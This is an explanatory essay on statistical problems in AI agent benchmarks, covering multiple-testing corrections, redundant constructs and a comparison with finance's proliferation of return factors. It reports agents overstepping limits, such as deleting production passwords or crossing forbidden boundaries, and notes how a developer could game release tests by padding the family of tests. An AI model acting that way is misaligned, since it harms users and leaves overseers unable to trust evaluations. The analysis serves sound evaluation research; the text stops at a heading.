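# Multiple testing and redundant measures in AI capability and propensity benchmarks

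## Benchmarks, constructs and the finance precedent

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring what a model does on them. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, researchers use them to track progress, and regulators refer to them when they ask for risk assessments. Many benchmarks measure what a model can do, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a program. Others are meant to measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it flatters its user, deceives, seeks power or oversteps its instructions. There are now hundreds of benchmarks, and many introduce a new name for the property they are meant to measure.

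A reader of such a claim must establish whether the reported differences between models are real or an accident of the tasks and comparisons the researchers chose, and whether the named property is new or an old one under a new label. Financial economists faced the same questions earlier, after their journals had published hundreds of variables that supposedly explained why some stocks earn more than others.

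### A new disposition and two doubts about it

Computer-use agents are AI systems that operate a desktop computer through its mouse and keyboard. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "blind goal-directedness" for these agents' tendency to pursue a user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks, 30 for each of three patterns. In the first, a harmless instruction becomes harmful in context, as when the user asks the agent to post the contents of a file that holds a threat. In the second, the instruction is ambiguous, as when the user asks for "a script" that tidies a directory and the directory contains two scripts, one of which deletes everything. In the third, the goal is contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving every user permission to read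 and change them. A separate language model judged whether the agent showed the tendency in each run and whether it completed the undesired action.

The average rate across nine models was 80.8%, ranging from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 (57 of 90 tasks) to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1 (86 of 90). A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between Opus and Claude Sonnet 4, which had a rate of 65.5%, could be. The main results table marks Opus as best and Sonnet as second-best on a gap of two tasks, and it has no error bars. If the 90 tasks are treated as a sample of the tasks that could have been written, a rate near 64% has a standard error of about five percentage points, more than twice the gap. On the first pattern the order reverses, with Sonnet at 16 tasks out of 30 and Opus at 19.

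The number of possible comparisons makes this worse. Nine models form 36 pairs, and comparing each pair on two metrics for each of three patterns makes 216 comparisons. If no two models truly differed, the conventional 5% threshold would still mark about 11 of these comparisons as significant. The 216 comparisons are the *family of tests*, the statistical term for the whole set from which someone could have picked a finding. The problem arises even if nobody runs the tests formally, because a reader who scans the table for a striking gap is choosing from the same set.

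Better statistics cannot resolve the other doubt, which is whether a new benchmark measures something new. Seven months later, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Overeager Coding Agents* that no existing benchmark measured "overeager" behaviour on benign tasks. In their typical case, a user asks an agent to tidy a directory, and the agent also deletes the only copy of the production passwords. They ran about 7,500 trials on 500 scenarios and backed their main comparisons with significance tests, so chance is a poor explanation of their headline results. But their survey of related work, which covers capability, harmful-content and prompt-injection suites, does not mention BLIND-ACT, where agents also delete files nobody asked them to delete.

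Other papers used similar names for what they measured. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) measured "unsanctioned behaviour" in 23 models, a month before Qu and colleagues' paper. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used "overreach" for actions beyond the assigned task, such as telephoning an airport when the task did not call for it. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured "scope adherence" in agents that test computer systems for security flaws. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured "authorization alignment" in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, which they described as, to their knowledge, the first benchmark to isolate that property from downstream harm. Such claims to be first usually come with a qualifier (benign tasks, security work, no reference to harm). With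 the qualifier they may well be true, but they leave open whether the property itself is new.

The definitions of blind goal-directedness and overeagerness do differ, at least partly. An agent that opens up file permissions exactly as its user asked has failed a BLIND-ACT task, but *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instructs its judge to "score fidelity to the instruction, not the instruction's wisdom". The definitions of overreach, scope adherence and authorization alignment are much harder to tell apart, and only scores from the same models on several of these benchmarks could show whether the three differ in behaviour.

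### Capability, propensity, construct

The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act distinguishes a model's *capabilities*, what it can do, from its *propensities*, what it is likely to do. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the code's lists of 13 capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, long-horizon planning and evading human oversight, and nine propensities, such as hallucination, discriminatory bias and power-seeking. A propensity can be observed only when the model is able to act in more than one way, so not taking a harmful action is evidence of restraint only if the model could have taken it.

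In BLIND-ACT, for example, the two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, completed the undesired action on only 21.1% and 17.7% of tasks, the lowest rates among the nine models. A benchmark that scored only completed harm would have ranked them safest. Yet the judge found the tendency in 84.4% and 88.8% of their runs, and Shayegani and colleagues concluded that these models were merely too weak to complete the actions they started.

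Caldwell and colleagues designed their tasks to measure capability and adherence separately. In each of the 30 tasks, the agent must recover a secret string that lies behind a boundary, so it can't succeed without crossing that boundary. One version of each task imposes no boundary, and the success rate there measures capability. The other version forbids the crossing, and the share of runs with no forbidden action measures adherence. Across eight models, capability ranged from 12.2% to 81.1% and adherence from 34.4% to 86.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 35.6 points higher on adherence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable models simply cross more boundaries. Caldwell and colleagues call the model-level results provisional, with good reason, since there are only 30 tasks.

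*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that adding estimates of a model's propensities to estimates of its capabilities slightly improves predictions of what it will do. Across 12 models and six ordinary benchmarks, the addition improved predictions of success on unfamiliar kinds of item by 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On familiar kinds of item, the improvement was 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance.

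Both sorts of property are examples of a *construct*, the thing a test's designers want to measure, as opposed to the score the test gives. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the score supports claims about the construct. That support can be weak. Qu and colleagues prepared two versions of each scenario, identical except for a paragraph stating what the agent had permission to do. The coding agent Claude Code took overeager actions in 0.0% of the paired scenarios with the paragraph and 17.1% without it. They interpreted the zero as a sign that the agent was matching its actions to the stated permissions, although the benchmark was supposed to test whether it could infer the limits itself. The rate for the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on which agent product it ran inside, so the model may not have a single level of overeagerness.

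In psychology, the *jangle fallacy* is assuming that two measures are different because their names differ. Anyone who counts overreach, scope adherence and authorization alignment as three dispositions because of their titles risks this mistake. The *jingle fallacy* is assuming that two measures are the same because they share a name. "Overeagerness" may be an example, since a model could do well on one measure of it and badly on another. Qu and colleagues use fixed rules that register a violation when, say, a particular file disappears, while the continuation audits ask a judge to weigh how ambiguous the request was and how easily someone could reverse the action.

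The evidence needed to catch either mistake is in a *score matrix*, a table with models as rows and benchmarks, or single test items, as columns. Checking for chance involves the numbers within a column, while checking for redundancy involves comparing columns to see whether each adds information that the others lack. BLIND-ACT's own results form a small matrix, with nine models and three patterns. Nine models are too few to establish whether the patterns reflect one underlying tendency or three. The patterns correlate with one another at between 0.59 and 0.81, but with nine models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.69 runs from about 0.05 to 0.93.

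### The supply of benchmarks

Benchmarks for blind goal-directedness and related constructs are a small share of the many benchmarks published. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword filter reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model and then by human reviewers left 445 articles that each introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Twenty-nine experts then coded every article using a common questionnaire. Of the benchmarks, 18.5% targeted reasoning, 8.1% alignment and 5.7% code generation.

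The review found that 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the review, concludes from this that reported differences between systems could be due to chance. The claim is rightly tentative, because a gap of 30 points on a thousand items is believable without a test, and the review did not count how many of the untested differences were small.

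The problems with what scores mean are less stark but harder to fix. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the articles, though the reviewers counted even an argument that the design better captured users' intentions. About 78% defined the phenomenon they measured, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others of similar phenomena. Such a comparison is the minimum needed to rule out a relabelled property, and it does not by itself show that the new benchmark measures something the old one misses. Because 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, some columns of any large score matrix will resemble each other by construction.

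These percentages are uncertain. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues also acknowledge that the search did not cover benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, and 89% on a fixed set of data. Nearly all (94%) acknowledged uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. Only 38% grounded their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. The other 62% had more freedom in defining "harmful" or "safe", so one word comes to cover several constructs. Yu and colleagues describe their exact counts as indicative, since people coded the benchmarks by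 hand.

The fixed data sets let different teams test different models on the same items, but any chance quirks in the choice of items also affect every team, year after year. Of the 210 benchmarks, 81% tested only risks that their designers had specified in advance, so many of them cover familiar risks, where benchmarks are most likely to overlap.

### What happened in finance

Until the 1970s, financial economists had a simple explanation for why some stocks earn more than others. In the capital asset pricing model, a stock's expected return depends only on how strongly the stock moves with the market as a whole. Researchers then found a growing number of exceptions. For example, companies whose shares were cheap relative to their accounting value earned more than the model predicted. In the 1990s, Eugene Fama and Kenneth French proposed a model with three return factors: the market, company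 size and this "value" effect. A *return factor* is a characteristic or portfolio that, according to its proponents, explains differences in average returns. The three factors also explained the return differences associated with several other candidates, including growth in a company's sales, so those needed no separate factors.

The order did not last, as Cochrane (2011) described in his *Presidential Address* to the American Finance Association. He listed momentum, accruals, credit risk and other strategies that the three factors did not explain, and spoke of "a zoo of new factors", a phrase that stuck. He asked which characteristics carry independent information about average returns and which "are subsumed by others". The usual method, sorting stocks into groups by a characteristic and comparing the groups' returns, could not settle this because nobody can sort stocks by 27 characteristics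 at once.

*… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (Harvey, Liu and Zhu, 2014) catalogues 316 return factors from 313 papers, 63 of them working papers. The factors range from price-earnings ratios to media coverage and political campaign contributions. The three economists knew that some were near-duplicates. They included two indexes of how hard it is for a company to raise money, each built by a different research team, and remarked that the two are probably highly correlated. They also included two versions of idiosyncratic volatility, the part of a stock's fluctuation that market-wide movements do not explain.

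The figure of 316 counts announced factors. It overstates the number of distinct ideas because some are duplicates, and understates the number researchers tried because a variable that fails to predict returns seldom reaches a journal. Harvey and colleagues regarded these missing results as perhaps the most important gap in their catalogue, and used the gap to argue for a stricter significance threshold, a proposal that other economists dispute. They added that finance journals rarely publish replications, which rewards proposing a new factor over carefully checking an old one.

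### How far the comparison carries

| In finance | In AI benchmarking | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| A return factor, such as momentum | A named property, such as overeagerness | Return factors compete to explain one outcome, average returns; named properties share no such outcome |
| Months of returns | Models, or test prompts | Models share data, developers and ancestry, and many prompts descend from a few originals |
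| Unpublished trials | Unreported evaluations | Software can write and screen test scenarios, so unreported trials may be far more numerous |
| Two indices of financial constraint | Scope adherence and authorization alignment | Economists can compute both indices for the same firms; benchmark authors often test different models |
| Future returns as a fresh test | New prompts as a fresh test | Evaluators can produce prompts at will; market history arrives one month at a time |
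| Past returns, which nobody can change | Test items, which become public | Developers can train a model on the items, by accident or on purpose |

The second row causes the most trouble in practice. Returns in successive months are close to uncorrelated, so each month adds nearly independent evidence. Models are less independent, because those from one developer tend to share training data and methods. Of the nine models in the BLIND-ACT study, four came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. If two scores rise together across such a group, the cause may be a common ability or disposition, or it may be shared training data and methods. The wide interval around the correlation of 0.69 assumes nine independent models, so it is, if anything, too narrow.

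Prompts in a benchmark can also share an origin. Zhang and colleagues built their 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, varying the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure. Qu and colleagues developed their 500 scenarios from 24 types, and *SNARE* (2026), a second benchmark of overeager behaviour, also draws on 24 types. The 2,160 runs in ScopeBench come from 30 tasks. Treating every run as independent therefore makes the error bars too small for claims about agents in general.

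A model can be trained on the questions used to test it, a problem with no close counterpart in past stock returns. According to Prandi and colleagues, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 confirmed that the model's training data included data from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Bean and colleagues note that performance dropped sharply when other researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, and they think contamination is the likely cause. Scores in a contaminated column of a score matrix may reflect which models saw the questions in training, in which case the column's correlations with other columns mean something different from what the benchmarks' names suggest.

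AI evaluators do have one large advantage over finance researchers. Harvey and colleagues regarded out-of-sample testing as the cleanest way to expose a spurious factor, but a true test requires waiting years for new returns. Someone who doubts the gap between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 can write 500 more tasks and test both models on them, as long as both remain available. Few teams seem to use this advantage, given that 89% of safety benchmarks use fixed data. It is also limited to adding tasks, the columns of the score matrix. Nobody can produce 50 new independent frontier models on request, so evaluators who want to test whether two dispositions go together across models have to wait for new rows, much as economists wait for new months of data.

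The comparison can also mislead because "factor" has two meanings. A return factor is a variable that somebody has proposed as an explanation of returns. In statistics, a *latent factor* is an unobserved variable that an analyst infers from scores that rise and fall together. If models that do well on one mathematics benchmark also do well on ten others, a single latent factor may account for all eleven sets of scores. The property named on a benchmark's title page is the counterpart of a return factor, while a latent factor is what may remain after the analyst merges duplicate benchmarks, so there can be hundreds of named properties but only a handful of latent factors.

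Finance uses "factor" to mean either a source of shared movement in returns or a source of extra return, and Cochrane warned against confusing the two. Stocks in one industry move together strongly, so they have a common factor in the first sense, but investors don't necessarily earn extra returns for holding them. Likewise, the latent factor that dominates the correlations among benchmarks may not be the one that matters for safety, and a very important disposition may barely affect the correlations if few benchmarks measure it.

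## Correcting for many tests when the list is fixed

Chance is easiest to rule out when the evaluator has a complete list of tests before seeing any results. For example, a developer might compare a new model with its predecessor on 20 named dispositions. The standard corrections take a few lines of code, but the evaluator still has to choose a claim worth testing and count the tests honestly.

### What the test should rule out

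A significance test checks whether the data contradict a statement called the *null hypothesis*. It produces a *p-value*, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null were true. An obvious null for a disposition, that the model never shows it, is nearly useless. A single instance, such as one unrequested file deletion, refutes it, and almost any model will produce one if run for long enough. Rejecting this null for 20 dispositions would show only that the model sometimes misbehaves.

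A better null hypothesis is that the true rate is no higher than some level that would matter. Suppose an agent deletes something it shouldn't in 10 of 300 independent runs. That is strong evidence against a true rate of 1% or less (p is about 0.001) but fairly weak evidence against a rate of 2% or less (p is about 0.08). If the developer decided beforehand to delay the release for any rate above 2%, these runs do not establish whether the true rate exceeds that threshold.

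To show that a model is safe, the developer has to reverse the null hypothesis and reject a deletion rate of *at least* 1%. An agent with a true rate of 1% would complete 300 runs without a deletion 4.9% of the time, so 300 clean runs are just enough to reject that hypothesis at the 5% level. A clean record over 100 runs shows very little, because the same agent would achieve it 37% of the time.

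The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. Two models almost never have exactly the same rate, so a test with a large enough sample will reject "no difference" even when the gap is too small to matter. The evaluator should instead choose the smallest gap that would change a decision and test whether the true gap exceeds it.

### How much evidence the prompts contain

Suppose one model shows a disposition on 10% of prompts and another on 11%. The usual test statistic, z, is the observed gap divided by its standard error. With n independent prompts per model, this is

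z = 0.01 / √(2 × 0.105 × 0.895 / n),

where 0.105 is the average of the two rates. With 10,000 prompts per model, z is about 2.3 and p about 0.02, below the conventional 5% threshold. With 300 prompts per model, the same gap gives a z of about 0.4 and a p-value of about 0.69. And if the null is that the gap is no larger than half a percentage point, z is only about 1.2 even with 10,000 prompts.

An evaluator can also run the calculation backwards to find out how many prompts a comparison needs. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for two models tested on the same prompts:

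N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)².

Here δ is the gap, σ is the standard deviation of the prompt-by-prompt difference in scores, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Giving both models the same prompts makes σ smaller because models tend to fail on the same items. Detecting a gap between 10% and 11% would take about 14,700 prompts per model if each model got a separate set. If the two models' results correlate at 0.5, about 7,400 shared prompts are enough.

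Many published rankings do not meet this standard. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were too small for the test to resolve. On an older public leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons fell short. The standard requires a z of about 2.8, which is stricter than ordinary significance, but results that fall between the two thresholds can be fragile. Two small open models, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, differed by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 sentence-completion items, and two common tests of that difference gave p = 0.049 and p = 0.054.

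These calculations assume that prompts are independent, and prompts written from one template are not. If a model misreads a scenario about tidying a directory, it will probably misread the version with different file names as well, so the second failure adds little information. The standard adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of prompts per template and r is the correlation between results from the same template. Suppose the 10,000 prompts are 100 variants of each of 100 templates, and r is 0.2. The variance rises by a factor of 20.8, and the prompts contain about as much information as 480 independent ones. If the same factor applies to the gap between the models, z falls from 2.3 to about 0.5. (When both models see the same templates, r should describe how similar the *gap* is within a template, which may be lower.)

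Kotawala checked how much this matters on real data by treating the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro as clusters. Six of the nine gaps were then unresolved, up from four, and two gaps that had seemed clearly resolved would take more than three times the available questions to resolve.

The formula also applies to claims about kinds of model. Suppose a study reports that models trained to reason at length deceive more than others, and its 12 models come from three developers, four from each. If models from one developer correlate at 0.7, the 12 provide about as much evidence as four independent models. Running each model on another 10,000 prompts would measure those 12 more precisely but add very little evidence about other developers' models.

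### Which tests belong to the family

The corrections below all use the number of tests in the family, which is easy to understate. If a team measures 20 dispositions in five models, words each prompt in three ways, scores the answers with two judge models and tries three thresholds for what counts as a failure, it has 1,800 possible tests. If there were no real effects, about 90 of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Even if the team publishes only 20, the family includes any others it could have published, as well as runs it abandoned because the results looked dull.

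*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing model evaluations, gives a small example that ranks nine models on MMLU, an older general-knowledge test, and highlights the eight gaps between neighbours. The example corrects for all 36 pairs because the results determine which models are neighbours. Three of the eight gaps are not significant after this correction. *MoE–LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) compares methods of adapting a language model to many languages. It also corrects for every pair of systems, 28 in total, so that the number of comparisons corrected for does not depend on which systems score best.

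Correcting for every test can mean that only very large effects remain significant. A team can instead write down the null, the sample size, the judge, the failure threshold and a short list of primary tests before seeing results. The correction then needs to cover only the primary tests, because the team has given up the freedom to choose among the rest. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), which trains a language model to describe data recorded over time, designates ten primary comparisons between its model and ten others, and reports the remaining comparisons as secondary, outside the correction. All ten primary results remained significant after correction. The weakest had a z of 6.12, so almost any correction would have given the same answer.

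A plan also prevents a subtler form of selection. Someone who tries two judges and three thresholds on one disposition and reports the strongest result has taken six chances. If the six were independent, the probability of at least one false finding would be 26% and not 5%. They are not independent, since both judges score the same answers, so the true figure is lower, but nobody can tell how much lower from the published result. The plan has to fix the stopping point too, because checking the results every day and stopping on a good one is another way of running many tests. (Evaluations that never stop need different tools, such as e-values.)

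A plan has this effect only if others can check it, for instance through a dated public copy. A plan also doesn't make a badly chosen test meaningful. For example, a team can register 20 tests of "the rate is zero" in advance and reject every one.

### Four procedures

Two error rates are in common use. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in the family of tests. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported findings that are false, counted as zero when there are no findings. The FDR never exceeds the family-wise error rate, because the share of false findings is at most one and is zero when no finding is false. If none of the effects is real, every finding is false, so the two rates are equal.

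To keep the chance of any false finding across m tests at or below 5%, the **Bonferroni** correction accepts a finding only if its p-value is at most 0.05/m. Each true null has at most a 0.05/m chance of producing a false finding, and the chance that at least one does is no more than the sum of these chances, which is at most 5%. This bound holds however the tests depend on each other.

**Holm's procedure** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold, and only the results before that one count as significant. This also keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% under any dependence. To see why, suppose m₀ of the nulls are true. When the procedure reaches the first of them, at least m₀ tests remain, so the threshold is no looser than 0.05/m₀. A false finding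 therefore requires at least one of the m₀ p-values to fall below 0.05/m₀, which has a probability of at most 5%. Every result that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under Holm, and sometimes others are too, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni, though it is easier to do by hand.

The **Benjamini–Hochberg** procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts all findings up to that rank, including any that missed their own threshold. Harvey and colleagues explain that applying a cutoff c to every test would produce at most about c × m false findings by chance. If k findings pass the cutoff, the estimated false share is c × m/k, and the procedure uses the largest cutoff that keeps this share at or below 5%. It controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or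 positively dependent, which roughly means that a small p-value in one test makes small p-values in the others more likely.

The **Benjamini–Yekutieli** procedure divides every Benjamini–Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 20 tests, this sum is about 3.6. The smaller thresholds control the false discovery rate (FDR) under any dependence between the tests.

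Positive dependence is plausible when one broad tendency affects several dispositions. For example, a compliant model may be both more sycophantic and easier to talk into harmful tasks. But some common comparisons are negatively related, such as model B's score minus A's and model C's score minus B's. If B scores too high by chance, the first difference grows and the second shrinks. The Benjamini–Hochberg theorem does not cover this case, although the procedure often keeps the false discovery rate within its target anyway.

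### An example with 20 dispositions

Suppose a developer compares two models on 20 dispositions. The seven smallest p-values are listed below, and the other 13 exceed 0.05. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025 for every test.

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.0019 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 | 0.0014 |
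| 3 | 0.0062 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 | 0.0021 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 | 0.0028 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 | 0.0035 |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 | 0.0042 |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.0036 | 0.0175 | 0.0049 |

Without correction, the developer would announce seven differences, although chance alone would produce an average of one false finding in 20 tests. Three differences remain significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, two under Bonferroni and Holm, and one under Benjamini–Yekutieli. The 5% for Benjamini–Hochberg is a long-run average over many such evaluations, so it does not mean that each of these three findings has a 95% chance of being real.

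Benjamini–Yekutieli can be less strict than Bonferroni when many p-values are small, because its threshold at rank k is looser once k exceeds the divisor, here 3.6. In an example by Harvey and colleagues with ten individually significant tests, three remained significant under Bonferroni, four under Holm and six under Benjamini–Yekutieli.

The number of tests matters at least as much as the choice of procedure. If the developer had tried 60 dispositions and left out 40 unremarkable ones, only the first finding would pass Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg, and none would pass Benjamini–Yekutieli. Dropping even two of the unremarkable dispositions after seeing the results would raise Benjamini–Hochberg's fourth threshold to 0.0111 and add a fourth finding.

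Adding tests that are almost certain to be significant has a similar effect. Suppose the developer adds five "rate is zero" tests, all with p-values close to zero. The finding with p = 0.011 moves from rank 4 of 20 to rank 9 of 25, where its Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is 0.018, so it passes even though nothing about that disposition has changed. The Bonferroni threshold instead falls to 0.002. A reader who sees an FDR correction should therefore check whether the family contains such tests.

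The procedures also disagree on real benchmarks. *ProactBench* (2026) introduced three new scores and correlated them with one another and with six existing benchmarks across 16 models, for a total of 36 pairs. Two of the new scores correlated significantly with all six existing benchmarks under every procedure. The third, called "recovery", had three significant correlations both before correction and under Benjamini–Hochberg, but none under Holm. With 16 models, a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.65 to survive Holm's procedure at that stage, so the test could easily have missed a fairly strong relationship. The Holm result therefore doesn't prove that recovery is a separate property.

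### Error rates and power in small evaluations

The guarantees are upper limits, so a procedure can be much stricter in practice than its nominal 5%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, measured this for evaluations with few test items while developing evalstats, a free statistics package. Arawjo simulated comparisons of three to 20 conditions (such as models or prompts) on the same items, using pass-or-fail, continuous and five-point scores. When no condition differed from the others, Arawjo recorded how often a procedure reported any difference. When one condition was best, Arawjo recorded how often the procedure separated it from every other condition, which is a demanding definition of power.

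The table gives averages over sample sizes from 15 to 1,000 items, except for the last column, which uses real benchmark results with 10 to 100 items.

| Procedure | False alarms, pass-or-fail | Power, pass-or-fail | Power, continuous | Power, real pass-or-fail data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 39.3% | 12.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 40.5% | 13.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 41.6% | 15.1% |
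| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 41.5% | 14.3% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 45.5% | 15.3% |

Shaffer's procedure refines Holm's for pairwise comparisons by ruling out impossible combinations. For example, if A equals B and B equals C, A cannot differ from C. Romano–Wolf resamples the items to estimate how strongly the comparisons depend on one another. This helps because Bonferroni and Holm correct for the worst case, but 20 copies of the same test would need no correction. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 items or more and Shaffer below that. With ten real items, Romano–Wolf's false-alarm rate reached 7.8%.

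Benjamini–Hochberg does not in general control the family-wise error rate, despite its false-alarm rate of 2.5% in the simulations. That rate was measured when no effect was real, the one situation in which the family-wise error rate equals the false discovery rate. When some effects are real, Benjamini–Hochberg loosens its thresholds for the rest, which accounts for part of its advantage in power but can raise the chance of at least one false finding well above 5%.

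Apart from Romano–Wolf, the procedures in the table were much stricter than necessary on small pass-or-fail samples. Holm's false-alarm rate was 0.2% with 15 items and 3.8% even with 1,000. The procedures differ in power by a few percentage points, which is little compared with what extra items can add. One of Arawjo's demonstrations tested eight prompts for sorting customer-support tickets, giving 28 pairwise comparisons. The corrected analysis ruled out the worst prompt in 3% of random draws of 20 tickets and 97% of draws of 80. Someone who picked the highest-scoring prompt on 20 tickets would have chosen an inferior one 43% of the time.

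A correction also relies on p-values or intervals that are accurate far into the tails, where small samples are least reliable. For the same 28 comparisons, Arawjo computed intervals with the bootstrap, a popular resampling method, and widened them to account for the number of comparisons. About 90% of the time, at least one interval still missed the true difference.

Biased scoring is a more serious problem, because no correction for the number of tests can remove it. Arawjo had six language models grade 860 student essays on four topics. On a sample of the essays, the models' average grades agreed with human grades at a level conventionally called "substantial". The models' grades differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics still differed significantly after a Holm correction. The human grades for all 860 essays showed no significant difference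 (p = 0.47). The models had mainly overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another.

The remedy is to have people grade a random sample, estimate the judges' errors from it and account for the uncertainty of that estimate in the test. With 30 human grades per topic, this gave p = 0.31. Over 300 repetitions with different random samples, it would have led to a false report 3.7% of the time. Benchmarks of dispositions often depend on a judge model, as BLIND-ACT does. A judge that rates one developer's style as more suspicious than another's would create a false difference that Bonferroni, Holm and the other methods in the table would not remove.

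### Screening and release decisions

Benjamini–Hochberg suits screening, where a false finding does little harm because the team can test the flagged dispositions again on fresh prompts. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses it for this reason in an exploratory search for the kinds of edit that improve a prompt. Benjamini–Yekutieli is the cautious choice when the dependence is unknown and the list is long, but it would have discarded two of the three leads in the example above. Holm suits a short list whose individual findings people will repeat as facts. Harvey and colleagues likewise prefer family-wise control when there are relatively few tests, since with very many it leaves few discoveries or none.

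All four procedures limit false alarms but miss more real effects, which may be the worse mistake when deciding whether to release a model. Suppose a single test at the 5% level would detect a real increase in deception 80% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the chance of detecting it falls to about 41%. A developer could therefore make a dangerous model easier to release by adding more tests and correcting for them.

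Reversing the null hypothesis solves much of this problem. Suppose the developer must show, for each of the 20 dispositions, that the rate is below an agreed limit, and may release the model only if all 20 tests succeed. A model that exceeds one of the limits can get through only if it passes that test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. No correction for 20 tests is necessary, because the model has to pass all of them. However, safe models will often fail. If a safe model has a 95% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it passes all 20 only 36% of the time. The developer can raise that figure by running more prompts, which seems a reasonable requirement for the party that wants to release the model.

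Where that is too expensive, someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed danger. *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (Harvey and Liu, 2020) presents a method for this kind of trade-off. An investor starts by assuming what share of strategies truly earn money, say 10%. The method resamples the historical returns, treats the best-looking 10% of strategies as truly profitable, and shifts the average return of the others to zero. This creates artificial data in which it is known which strategies are profitable. The method resamples these data many times and counts the false discoveries and misses at each possible cutoff.

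Harvey and Liu applied the method to 484 investment strategies, of which 22% had a t-statistic (which works like z in large samples) above 2. Assuming 10% of the strategies were real, they found that a cutoff of 2.4 kept the share of false discoveries at 5%. An investor who considered a false discovery five times as costly as a miss might accept one false discovery for every five misses, which gave a cutoff of 2.6. Both cutoffs are below the 3.0 that Harvey and colleagues had made popular. Harvey and Liu add that 3.0 was never meant as a universal rule.

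For a dangerous disposition, a miss would normally be worse than a false alarm, the reverse of the investor's case. If a miss is five times as bad, the evaluator might accept five false alarms per miss, which calls for a lower cutoff than the investor's. Harvey and Liu call this ratio a heuristic, and it is a rough one. To minimise total harm, the evaluator would lower the cutoff until avoiding one more miss no longer justified the added false alarms, and the ratio of false alarms to misses at that point need not be five.

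Their definition of the miss rate, as a share of everything the test dismisses, also transfers badly to safety testing. If five of 100 fund managers are skilled and a test finds three without any false alarms, it has missed two of the 97 it dismissed, or about 2%. With 1,000 managers and the same five skilled ones, the figure falls to 0.2%, which they consider a deservedly better result. For safety, what matters is the share of real cases missed, which is two of five in both examples. Under their definition, a developer could improve its record by adding hundreds of harmless dispositions to the list.

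An evaluator could adapt the method by resampling templates instead of months, keeping all dispositions together to preserve their dependence. The result would still depend heavily on the assumed share of real effects. For the 484 strategies, changing that share from 10% to zero raised the cutoff from 2.4 to 3.2. Twenty dispositions provide far less information about the right share than 484 strategies do.

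## Correcting for many tests when software searches for behaviours

The corrections for a fixed list of tests depend on the number of tests, which an evaluator can count only if someone wrote the list in advance. Language models now choose many of the tests. They propose a behaviour, test it and use the result to choose the next one, so the number of tests depends on the results, and often nobody reports it.

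### How automated auditors search

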